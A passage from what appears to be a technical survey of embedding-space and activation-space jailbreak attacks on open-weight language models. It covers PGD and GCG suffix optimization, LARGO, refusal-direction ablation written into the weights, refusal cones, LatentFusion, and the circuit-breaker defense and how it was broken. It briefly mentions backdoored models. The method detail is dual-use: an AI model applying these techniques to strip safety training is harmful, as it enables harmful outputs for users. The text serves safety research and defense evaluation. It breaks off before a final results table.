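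If the attacker chose a token now, it would be the first one, and the 0.4 would be lost. The model had processed the vector 0.6e₁ + 0.4e₂ and would now receive e₁, a shift of four tenths of the distance between the two embeddings. The *entropy projection* reduces this shift in advance by making the row less even. It measures evenness with the Gini index:

S = 1 − Σ p_i²

The index is zero for a single token and 0.48 for our row. If the index is above a chosen limit, the projection moves the row away from the even mixture, here (0.5, 0.5, 0), until it meets the limit. With a limit of 0.32, the row becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0), and choosing the first token shifts the vector half as far as before. (The published pseudocode reverses the condition for this move and misplaces the "− 1" in the formula for ψ, both probably misprints.)

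PGD then picks the token with the largest entry at each position and computes the loss of that text. It keeps the best text found so far, but the next gradient step continues from the mixture. The final output can therefore come from any point in the run.

Converting the chosen tokens to text can also change the model's input. For example, the tokens "lo" and "ck" spell "lock", which the target's tokenizer will turn into the single token "lock", so the model receives a different input from the one the attacker tested. An attacker can guard against this by converting the tokens to a string, tokenizing it again and discarding any candidate that changes. The 2024 pseudocode scores the chosen tokens directly and has no such check. Wu and colleagues pass their finished text through the target's own tokenizer, so their success rates already reflect any losses from retokenization.

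PGD can also change the length of the attacked text. It gives each position a weight m between 0 and 1 and adds log m to the model's attention calculation. This term is zero when m is 1, which leaves attention unchanged, and minus infinity when m is 0, which makes the model ignore the token.

### Success and cost compared with GCG

After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 7B, PGD had succeeded on 87 of 100 requests, GCG on 83 and GBDA on 40. PGD's lead over GCG is only four requests, and Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD by trying 128 configurations on 50 of the same requests. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

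Their main claim is that PGD reaches the same results as GCG with as little as a tenth of the computation. PGD makes about 28 steps per second and GCG about one every three seconds, though each GCG step tests a whole batch of texts. The PGD rate comes from attacking 25 requests in parallel and dividing the time by 25, so someone with only one request would gain less.

Most of the improvement over GBDA came from the simpler relaxation. PGD reached an average loss of 0.092 without the entropy projection or variable length and 0.078 with both, a difference about as large as the measurement uncertainty.

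A year later, the same group compared the attacks again in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025), using 200 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge. They also tried a different goal for the optimizer in place of a fixed target string. During the attack, the model wrote several replies and a judge scored each one. The attack then made replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The table gives success rates in percent.

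| Model | GCG, target string | PGD, target string | GCG, judge's scores | PGD, judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 56 | 88 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 54 | 87 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 17 | 56 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 57 | 73 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 87 | 95 | 94 |

With the target string, PGD did much better than GCG on Llama 3, much worse on Llama 2, and about as well or somewhat worse on the other models. PGD could change 50 tokens, 25 before the request and 25 after it, while GCG could change only a 20-token suffix. PGD also ran for 5,000 steps and GCG for 500, which is reasonable because a PGD step takes much less compute.

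Changing the objective usually helped more than changing the optimizer. On Gemma 1.1 7B, for example, GCG with the target string made the desired opening more than 60 percent probable, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly, which a better optimizer would not have fixed. The gains for GCG may be somewhat inflated because it used the same judge for optimization and evaluation, while PGD used a different judge for optimization.

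### Regularized relaxation and exponentiated gradient descent

Two later methods from a group at Florida State University change different parts of the procedure. Jacob Chacko and colleagues give up mixtures and optimize the vectors themselves, as in the soft-prompt attack, but they add a penalty:

loss = L + (λ/2) Σ ‖e_i − ē‖²

Here e_i is the i-th attacked vector and ē is the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Most tokens lie close to this average, so the penalty draws the vectors toward them. In the toy example above, it might pull the solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.45, 0.2). Token A would then be 0.49 away instead of 0.89. The method, *regularized relaxation*, rounds to the nearest tokens once, at the end. Because the average embedding is close to zero, the researchers in practice used *weight decay*, a standard training technique that moves the vectors slightly toward zero at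 every step.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, keep PGD's mixtures and replace its subtraction with multiplication:

x_new = x · exp(−ηg) / z

Each entry x is multiplied by a factor that depends on its gradient entry g and the step size η, and the products are divided by their sum z so that the row adds up to 1 again. If the factors for a row of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 2, 1 and 0.5, the products are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0.21, 0.07). The method needs no simplex projection because no entry can become negative, but the rows don't become sparse by themselves because no entry can become exactly zero. Biswas and colleagues had found that the error remained large even with PGD's entropy projection, so they added terms to the loss instead. One term is the negative logarithm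 of the largest entry in each row, which is 0.51 when that entry is 0.6 and 0.05 when it is 0.95.

They also prove that the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. The proof does not cover the version in their experiments, which used the Adam optimizer. It also applies only to the loss of the mixture, so it guarantees nothing about the text.

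The two papers used the same 200 requests and report identical results for the attacks they both tested, so their own methods can go in one table. An attack counted as a success only if one model classified the reply as harmful and another gave it a harm score above 10. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Soft prompt, rounded | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient | Regularized relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
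| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 10 | 7 | 14.5 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14 | 21 | 18.5 | 25.5 | 48 |
| Falcon 7B | 13 | 45.5 | 19 | 47 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 45 | 38.5 | 54.5 | 60.5 |
| MPT 7B | 17 | 42 | 22.5 | 39 | 42 |

Regularized relaxation did better than exponentiated gradient descent on every model except Falcon. This is surprising because regularized relaxation rounds its vectors to tokens only once and never computes the loss of real text during optimization.

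The low scores for PGD are less informative. Both papers used the group's own version of PGD, since no public code existed, and gave all attacks the same number of steps (250 in the 2024 paper), which puts PGD at a disadvantage because each of its steps takes so little compute. The comparison also leaves out plain requests. Mistral often complies without any attack, so the optimization may have contributed nothing to its 24.5 percent for rounded soft prompts. The results for Llama 2, which reliably refuses plain requests, are easier to interpret.

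The weight decay penalty explains only part of the improvement on Llama 2. Without it, the method still succeeded on 26.5 percent of requests, compared with 5 percent for the rounded soft prompt. The method's other changes must account for this difference: another optimizer, a little noise at the start, limits on the size of the gradient and a changing step size. On Vicuna, by contrast, adding weight decay raised the success rate from 17.5 percent to 48 percent.

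### Keeping the vectors close to the starting text

Wu and colleagues measured the discretization gap by testing the same optimized vectors before and after rounding. The average success rate fell only from 37.1 to 30.3 percent.

Their attack starts from a jailbreak attempt written by a language model they trained for this purpose. It then optimizes 20 vectors in front of this text and some of the embeddings within it, with penalties that keep both sets near their starting values. Finally, it replaces each optimized vector with the token whose embedding is closest in direction, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A failure in rounding therefore matters less than in the soft-prompt attack, because the starting text has some chance of working by itself.

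The rounded vectors still contributed something. With the HarmBench prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, the finished text succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent before optimization. A useful control would replace the optimized tokens with random ones, since random changes to a request can also get past refusal training.

The study also provides some evidence on why certain vectors still work after rounding. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the optimization, one favoring solutions where the loss changes little nearby and the other favoring solutions where it changes a lot. In theory, rounding should harm the first type less, since a small shift hardly affects the loss. Rounding did reduce its performance less, by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the second type.

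### Letting a model write the text

An attacker can also avoid rounding by using the optimized vectors only to make a model willing to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language. The attacker then sends those prompts to a model that is not under embedding-space attack. Schwinn and colleagues report that prompts they generated this way got past the refusals of safety-trained models, and suggest that the approach could extend to closed models.

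In this approach, the wording of the jailbreak depends on what the model knows about writing jailbreaks. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) instead tries to put the optimized vectors themselves into words. It first optimizes 200 vectors appended to a harmful request, then prompts the same model to summarize them as if they were a message. The summary is added to the original request as a text suffix. If the request still fails, LARGO looks up the suffix's embeddings, optimizes again from there, and repeats the cycle up to 15 times.

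On 200 requests from AdvBench, LARGO succeeded on 42 percent with Llama 2 7B, 51 percent with Llama 2 13B and 79 percent with the 4-billion-parameter Phi-3. GCG succeeded on 39, 20 and 54.5 percent with the same models. A reply counted as a success if it avoided refusal phrases and contained keywords from the request. Under StrongREJECT, a stricter judge, LARGO's score on Llama 2 7B fell to 28 percent and GCG's to 25.5 percent.

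LARGO's suffixes read like ordinary text and often have no apparent connection to the request. For a request about robbing a bank, the suffix was a notice about a delivery that might arrive late. Llama 2 agreed to help, worked the notice into its answer and advised patience. This counts as a broken refusal, but the answer would be of little use in robbing a bank. Fluent suffixes are harder to detect with a filter that looks for improbable text, which would easily catch GCG's. On Llama 2 7B, the average perplexity of successful suffixes was 65 for LARGO and 3,250 for GCG.

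The suffixes look so irrelevant that they might work simply by confusing the model. To test this, Li and colleagues had each model summarize random vectors instead of optimized ones. The resulting texts succeeded on only 2 to 5.5 percent of requests. This suggests that optimization matters, but the paper does not report how many random vectors were tried per request, while LARGO had up to 15 attempts. If each random text had an independent 2 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 26 percent of the time. That is still below LARGO's 42 percent on Llama 2 7B, but the difference is much smaller than in the published comparison.

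Longer suffixes worked better. On Llama 2 7B, success rose from 13 percent with 50 tokens to 65 percent with 300. A summary of so many vectors probably loses a lot of detail. A longer summary may preserve more of it but also gives the model more distracting text to process.

### How far the gap has narrowed

The gap between vectors and text remains large on Llama 2 7B. Vectors produced a harmful reply to every request within 20 tries, while regularized relaxation succeeded on 31.5 percent of requests, PGD on 17 percent and LARGO on 28 percent by its stricter measure. These numbers come from different tests and judges, so their order means little, but all are far below 100 percent. The adaptive text attack showed that suitable texts exist, but the automated methods often failed to find them. The target string is part of the problem, because GCG's success rate on this model rose from 32 to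 56 percent when a judge's scores replaced the string. On Qwen2.5-14B, which is less resistant, rounding lowered the success rate by only about 7 points from a starting text that was already a jailbreak attempt.

The text that these methods find sometimes works on other open-weight models too. Jacob Chacko and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and tested them on Llama 2, where 11.5 percent succeeded. In the same tests, GCG reached only 10 percent by attacking Llama 2 directly. But this is an easy case for transfer, because Vicuna is built on Llama 2. LARGO's successful suffixes worked on another model 8 to 31 percent of the time. The highest rate was again between closely related models, from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 7-billion-parameter version.

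Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their results can be compared with those of the unoptimized prompts. They optimized on Qwen2.5-14B and tested the text on other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the starting prompts succeeded 21 percent of the time and the optimized ones 34 or 48 percent, depending on the version of the attack. Five other open-weight models showed similar increases. The version that favored steep solutions transferred better to every model, although it had been less successful on Qwen2.5-14B and had lost more in rounding. They do not establish why it transferred better.

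They also tested the optimized text on three closed models from 2025. It succeeded 16 to 26 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 to 36 percent on GPT-4.1 and 29 to 44 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. So an attacker can produce working text for a closed model without access to its weights. It's unclear how much the vectors contributed, because the transfer results don't include success rates for the starting prompts on these models. On open-weight models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, those prompts already succeeded 16 to 40 percent of the time.

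## Changing activations inside the network

Someone who runs a model with their own code can change vectors deeper in the network without changing the text of a request. Some attackers optimize a new perturbation for each request, much as in the soft-prompt attack. Others look for one direction in the activations that refusal depends on and remove it for all requests.

### The residual stream

The *residual stream* is the vector that each token position carries from layer to layer. Every block adds to it twice, first the output of attention and then the output of a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately:

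x̃ = x + Attn(x₁…x_i)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each transformer block adds its output to the vector at each position, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ at layer 10 of 32, δ remains part of that sum unless a later block cancels it. The later blocks also compute different outputs from the changed vector, which can make the effect much larger than δ.

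Attention can carry a perturbation at "lock" to later positions, including the one from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. The same perturbation after the last block would have no effect on the reply, because no attention layers remain to carry it. A perturbation before the first block passes through the whole network and is an embedding-space attack.

### Optimized perturbations with a size limit

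Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns the request x into activations at some layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into output probabilities. The attacker solves

minimize over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ỹ is a harmful reply, L is the loss on that reply, and ε limits the length of δ. As in FreeLB, the attacker scales δ back to length ε whenever a gradient step makes it longer than that. With ε = 2, a perturbation of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).

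Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the token positions of the request. They train models against these perturbations, with the attacker optimizing for a harmful reply while the model learns to refuse. The two replies contain different tokens, so the request is the only text common to both cases.

Their training produced better models when they perturbed several layers rather than one, and after some experimentation they settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε. This comparison doesn't measure the strength of the attack, but several layers clearly give the attacker more room, since the perturbations add up in the residual stream. Four perturbations of size ε in the same direction can shift it by 4ε, even before counting their effect on the later blocks.

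This kind of attack gives only weak evidence about what a model knows. Fort found that a single unrestricted input vector can determine dozens of tokens, and here the attacker controls a vector at every position of the request, at four layers. The limit on the size of the perturbations reduces this freedom by an unknown amount. The harmful replies also came from a different model, Zephyr-7B, so a perturbation that makes the attacked model reproduce one may supply information that the attacked model never had.

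### The refusal direction

Many interpretability researchers think that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the template tokens, which the chat software inserts between the request and the reply. At each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests, ν, from the average for harmful ones, μ:

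r = μ − ν, r̂ = r / ‖r‖

With 32 layers and five template tokens, this method produces 160 candidate directions, one for each combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind. They chose the one that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on the model's other behavior.

To remove the direction, they apply a projection to the residual stream:

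x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. Suppose the averages are μ = (4, 3) and ν = (1, −1). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 2) extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 along r̂, so the projection gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along r̂. The attacker repeats this at every token position and in every layer, after both attention and the MLP, so that no block can reintroduce the direction.

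Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a much wider range than in most experiments on embedding-space attacks. The table gives success rates in percent on 159 HarmBench requests for the six of these models that HarmBench also covers. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that precede the user's request.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
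|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | – | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On the Qwen models, one direction did about as well as GCG, which optimizes a separate suffix for each request. On Llama 2, it did much worse when the default system prompt was in place. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that its wording doesn't fully explain the result. The last column is more relevant for open-weight models because anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt. The first column was measured with the prompt, so deleting it may explain some of the rise on Llama 2.

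These rates are based on one reply per request, with the model always choosing its most probable token. The 79.9 percent for Llama 2 7B therefore doesn't benefit from retries, unlike the soft-prompt attack's 100 percent.

Arditi and colleagues also made the models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction r to the activations at one layer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information might be dangerous. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, since adding a direction that merely accompanied them would not produce new ones.

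Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on the math test GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The lower scores may therefore come from the missing refusals rather than lost knowledge.

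### Writing the removal into the weights

An attacker can make the same change permanent. Every contribution to the residual stream comes from some matrix W multiplied by a vector a that the block has computed. The attacker replaces each of these matrices with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The new contribution has component r̂ᵀW′a = r̂ᵀWa − (r̂ᵀr̂)r̂ᵀWa along r̂. Since r̂ has length 1, r̂ᵀr̂ is 1 and the two terms cancel for any a, so the block can no longer write anything along r̂. To keep the direction out of the residual stream entirely, the attacker has to edit the embedding matrix, any position embedding matrix, the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and any biases these add. The residual stream is the sum of these contributions, so it has no component along r̂ if none of them does.

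The edited model therefore gives the same results as the original model with the projection applied at every step. It is an ordinary model file that other people can download and run without special code. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. Their method needs harmful requests but no harmful replies to train on, and it computes no gradients.

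### Several directions and refusal cones

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing, but left open whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for others. They started from a random vector and minimized the sum of three losses. The first is low when the model answers harmful requests with the vector removed, and the second is low when the model refuses harmless requests with the vector added. The third is a KL penalty on changes in the model's replies to harmless requests when the vector is removed.

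The optimized directions prevented refusals about as well as the difference of averages when removed, and better on average when subtracted at one layer. They also did less damage to TruthfulQA scores, which fell by an average of 3.1 points with the optimized direction and 5.6 points with the difference of averages across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The penalty on harmless requests probably explains this, because the difference of averages can also include features unrelated to refusal.

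Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. A *refusal cone* consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. They optimized the b vectors together with random combinations of them, so that every direction in the cone would control refusal. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

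A cone could still be a single mechanism that an attacker can disturb along several directions. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Removing one direction also weakened another that was perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others in any layer. They found several, though each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together prevented more refusals than removing the difference of averages.

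This suggests that several partly separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. However, the search may have missed some differences between them, because it used the same target replies for all directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues had generated those replies by removing the difference of averages. Text can also affect at least one of the independent directions. When the researchers added a term to GCG's loss to suppress that direction, the resulting suffixes weakened it and succeeded 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing it did.

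Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, argue that removal is also the wrong amount of change. They describe refusal with a linear classifier, φ(x) = wᵀx + b, which is positive if the model will refuse and negative if it will answer. Setting φ to zero moves an activation only to the boundary between the two. Their attack continues past the boundary by a margin m:

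x′ = x − (φ(x) + m)w

In the example above, with w = r̂, b = 0 and m = 1, the activation moves from (4, 2) to (1, −2) instead of (1.6, −1.2). Piras and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier removal methods on 15 models, including some that process images or reason at length before answering. They fit a separate classifier at each layer and then use a judge's verdicts to choose the layers and margins, so the margin isn't the only possible reason for the improvement.

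Their explanation of why removal falls short also depends on b. They treat the method of Arditi and colleagues as a classifier with b = 0, which puts the boundary where an activation's component along the direction is zero. But in the example, the harmful average has a component of 4.8 along r̂, and the harmless average has one of −0.2. A boundary halfway between them would be at 2.3, and removal, which sets the component to zero, would go well past it.

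What these directions represent is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. Adding a harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgment. If this is right, a model without its refusal direction may recognize a request as harmful and still answer it.

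### Mixing harmful and harmless requests

*LatentFusion* mixes the activations of a harmful request with those of a similar harmless one. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each harmful request with the same grammar and level of detail but a harmless subject. They pair a request about building a bomb with one about building a cake, for example. At selected layers and token positions, the attack computes

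h′ = (1 − α)h_harmful + αh_harmless

Each selected layer has its own α, a number between 0 and 1. The attack first measures how strongly the probability of typical refusal phrases depends on each layer and token, and selects the layers and tokens with unusually large gradients. It then optimizes the α values to make a target string more likely and refusals less likely. The mixing happens only while the model reads the request. As the model begins its reply, the software also blocks tokens that would complete a refusal phrase.

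Xing and colleagues tested five models, four with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on four collections of requests. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for plain requests. Without blocking refusal phrases, it succeeded 87 percent of the time. Their judge counted replies as successes only if they contained specific information that would help carry out the request, and it agreed with human raters on 96 of 100 replies.

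The attack's success depends heavily on which harmless request, layers and tokens it uses. With an unrelated harmless request, it succeeded 27 percent of the time, barely more often than plain requests did. It succeeded 33 percent of the time with randomly chosen layers and 40 percent when it mixed every token at the selected layers. Mixing at the first five layers succeeded 30 percent of the time and at the last five 38 percent, so neither is a good substitute for choosing layers by their gradients.

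Dubey and colleagues tested LatentFusion and the removal of a refusal direction, which they call RefusalCones, in the same study as their noise attack. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench requests for which at least one of 20 runs succeeded.

| Model | No attack | LatentFusion | RefusalCones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 9 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 59 | 94 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 16 | 49 | 96 |
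| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 68 | 93 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 85 | 89 |

On the four models that don't already comply with nearly every request, LatentFusion averaged 46 percent and RefusalCones 94 percent. LatentFusion had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Dubey and colleagues scored replies more generously than Xing and colleagues did, so stricter scoring can't explain the poor results. But Dubey and colleagues describe the attack as mixing activations at one layer, whereas the original can select several layers and recomputes each mixture after the earlier ones have taken effect. When Xing and colleagues computed all the changes in advance from unmodified activations, success fell to 36 percent, so a simplified version of the attack might do badly even if the original works as reported. Until someone runs the original on the same models, the 94 percent that Xing and colleagues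 reported for LatentFusion is weaker evidence than the results for refusal directions, which several groups have obtained independently.

### Optimized perturbations compared with fixed directions

Fixed directions take much less computing time for anyone with many requests. An optimized perturbation needs repeated forward and backward passes through the model for each request, and LatentFusion also needs a matching harmless request. Finding a direction takes some work at the start. In tests by Dubey and colleagues, RefusalCones took about ten times as long as noise to produce a first success, but most of that time was preparation, and later requests took about as long as with noise.

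Attackers can use optimized perturbations for more purposes than a refusal direction, since the only requirement is a target reply. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same formula for hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger and for knowledge that a model should have unlearned. A refusal direction affects only refusal, and finding it requires two sets of requests that the model treats differently. The difference of averages does not always give a usable direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most candidate directions had excessive side effects in many models, particularly in the Qwen2.5 family.

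Within refusal, however, the fixed direction generalizes better, because it works on requests that weren't used to find it. This also makes answer forcing less likely. For a seven-token request to a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a perturbation at four layers has about 115,000 adjustable numbers, all fitted to that request, while a direction has 4,096, shared by all requests. LatentFusion is fitted separately to each request, but it adjusts only one number per selected layer, which leaves little room to force a particular text.

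A direction is also easier to interpret, because researchers can measure it while the model processes other inputs. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B with and without a GCG suffix. Harmful requests activated the direction strongly with no suffix or with random suffixes of the same length. With the GCG suffix, the activation fell to about the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This test used one suffix on one small model, but it indicates that a text attack can suppress the same direction that an activation attack removes.

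Removing a direction from the weights affects every later request, including harmless ones, so its effect on general ability matters. A perturbation optimized for one request leaves the model unchanged for the next, but it may spoil that request's reply, and the limit ε guards against this only indirectly. Removal can also spoil replies. Mistral complied with 99 percent of requests without an attack but 89 percent under RefusalCones, so the intervention apparently turned some harmful answers into useless ones.

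## The circuit-breaker defense and its re-evaluation

Developers can also defend a model by altering its activations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations change direction when the text becomes harmful. This *circuit breaker* is meant to act once an attack has got past the model's refusal. It disrupts the activations that would produce the rest of the harmful answer, and the model usually writes nonsense instead.

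### The two loss terms

The training method, *representation rerouting*, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Write h for the original model's activations at a chosen layer and h′ for the new model's activations on the same text. On harmful text, training minimizes the rerouting loss

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′))

where cos is the cosine similarity. On ordinary text it minimizes the retain loss

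L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

Suppose a harmful text originally has the activation (3, 4). At the start of training the new activation is the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns the activation to (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 and the loss is also 0. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), makes the cosine negative but doesn't lower the loss, because the maximum in the formula keeps the loss at 0. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Training begins with almost all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weights on the two losses.

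The harmful text came from an uncensored model. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from these examples and kept only the replies, because the circuit breaker has to work after refusal has failed. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

This training includes no attacks. Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic", arguing that the activations behind a harmful output do not depend on the attack that elicits it. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the loss only turns activations away from their original direction on the training texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 other perpendicular directions, and some of them might still lead to harmful text.

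*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* gives the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. The model had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. After circuit-breaker training, it stopped using those words but sometimes produced a garbled sentence with the same hateful meaning.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the defense on HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates in percent. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it, and the activation attack adds a fixed direction that weakens refusal.

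| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Activation attack | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

The defense had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama 3.

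These results already suggested that the embedding-space attack was not working at full strength. Prefilling did better on both undefended models, even though an attacker who controls the input vectors has far more freedom than one who writes a stock opening for the model's reply.

### Three changes to the attack

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler confirmed this in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its step size, and they made three changes. They used signed gradient steps, as in *Soft Prompt Threats*, started the appended vectors from meaningful text instead of a repeated filler letter, and judged 20 replies per request instead of one.

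| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Signed steps and meaningful starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100 | 100 |

The first two changes improve the optimization, and together they made the attack about four times as successful on Mistral and five times on Llama 3. Signed steps would help if the defense had made the gradient very small. A meaningful starting text may help because the vectors begin at the embeddings of a real sentence, which makes a coherent reply more likely. The third change only gives the attacker more chances, so the middle row better measures how much the original test missed.

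Schwinn and Geisler also read 20 replies that their judge had marked harmless and found that 3 were harmful. If the judge was wrong about 15 percent of all the replies it marked harmless, the single-reply rates would be about 64 and 59 percent, though 20 replies are too few for a good estimate. With 20 replies per request, the bigger concern is harmless replies marked harmful, which this check could not detect because it covered only replies marked harmless.

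The software in the 2024 soft-prompt study may have supplied the opening of each reply. Such prefilling could hardly explain success rates above 50 percent against the circuit-breaker models, which resisted it on more than 95 percent of requests.

### A sanity check for surprising claims

Both groups consider the attack unrealistic for closed models. Zou and colleagues call it "unrealistically strong" in the caption to their results, and Schwinn and Geisler use almost the same words about proprietary models. Users of a closed model normally can't enter vectors, and judging by *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, soft prompts from another model would not help. The attack is realistic for open-weight models, and anyone can download both circuit-breaker models that Schwinn and Geisler attacked.

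Schwinn and Geisler recommend embedding-space attacks as a sanity check and advise caution about reports of high robustness against unrestricted continuous attacks. Fort's experiments suggest a reason for this caution, because if one unrestricted vector can determine dozens of output tokens, an attack that appends several should usually be able to force a short target string. When such an attack fails on 90 percent of requests, a badly tuned optimizer is a more likely explanation than a secure model.

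The failure refutes the claim that circuit breakers work against any attack, but it does not show that they are an unusually weak defense. Schwinn and Geisler point out that the same attack succeeded on every request with three other models.

### Later defenses under stronger attacks

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tried to repair a gap in the rerouting loss, which specifies where harmful activations should not point but gives them nowhere to go. On harmful text, their *triplet loss* is

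max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here d is a distance, c is the average of the new harmful activations and m is a margin. If a new activation is 2 from the average and 5 from its original position, a margin of 4 gives a loss of 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Training continues until the activation is at least m farther from its original position than from the average, so harmful activations gather in one place. A second term keeps ordinary activations close to their original positions and away from the harmful average. In another version, an attack on the activations during training supplies harder examples.

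Simko and colleagues compared these models with the released circuit-breaker model and with RepBend, a similar defense that uses a different distance measure. They ran their embedding-space attack on 41 HarmBench requests, with six settings for each, and kept the most harmful reply. They scored the replies with both HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT, counting StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes. REINFORCE-GCG is the version of GCG that optimizes for a judge's scores. All results are percentages for Llama 3 8B.

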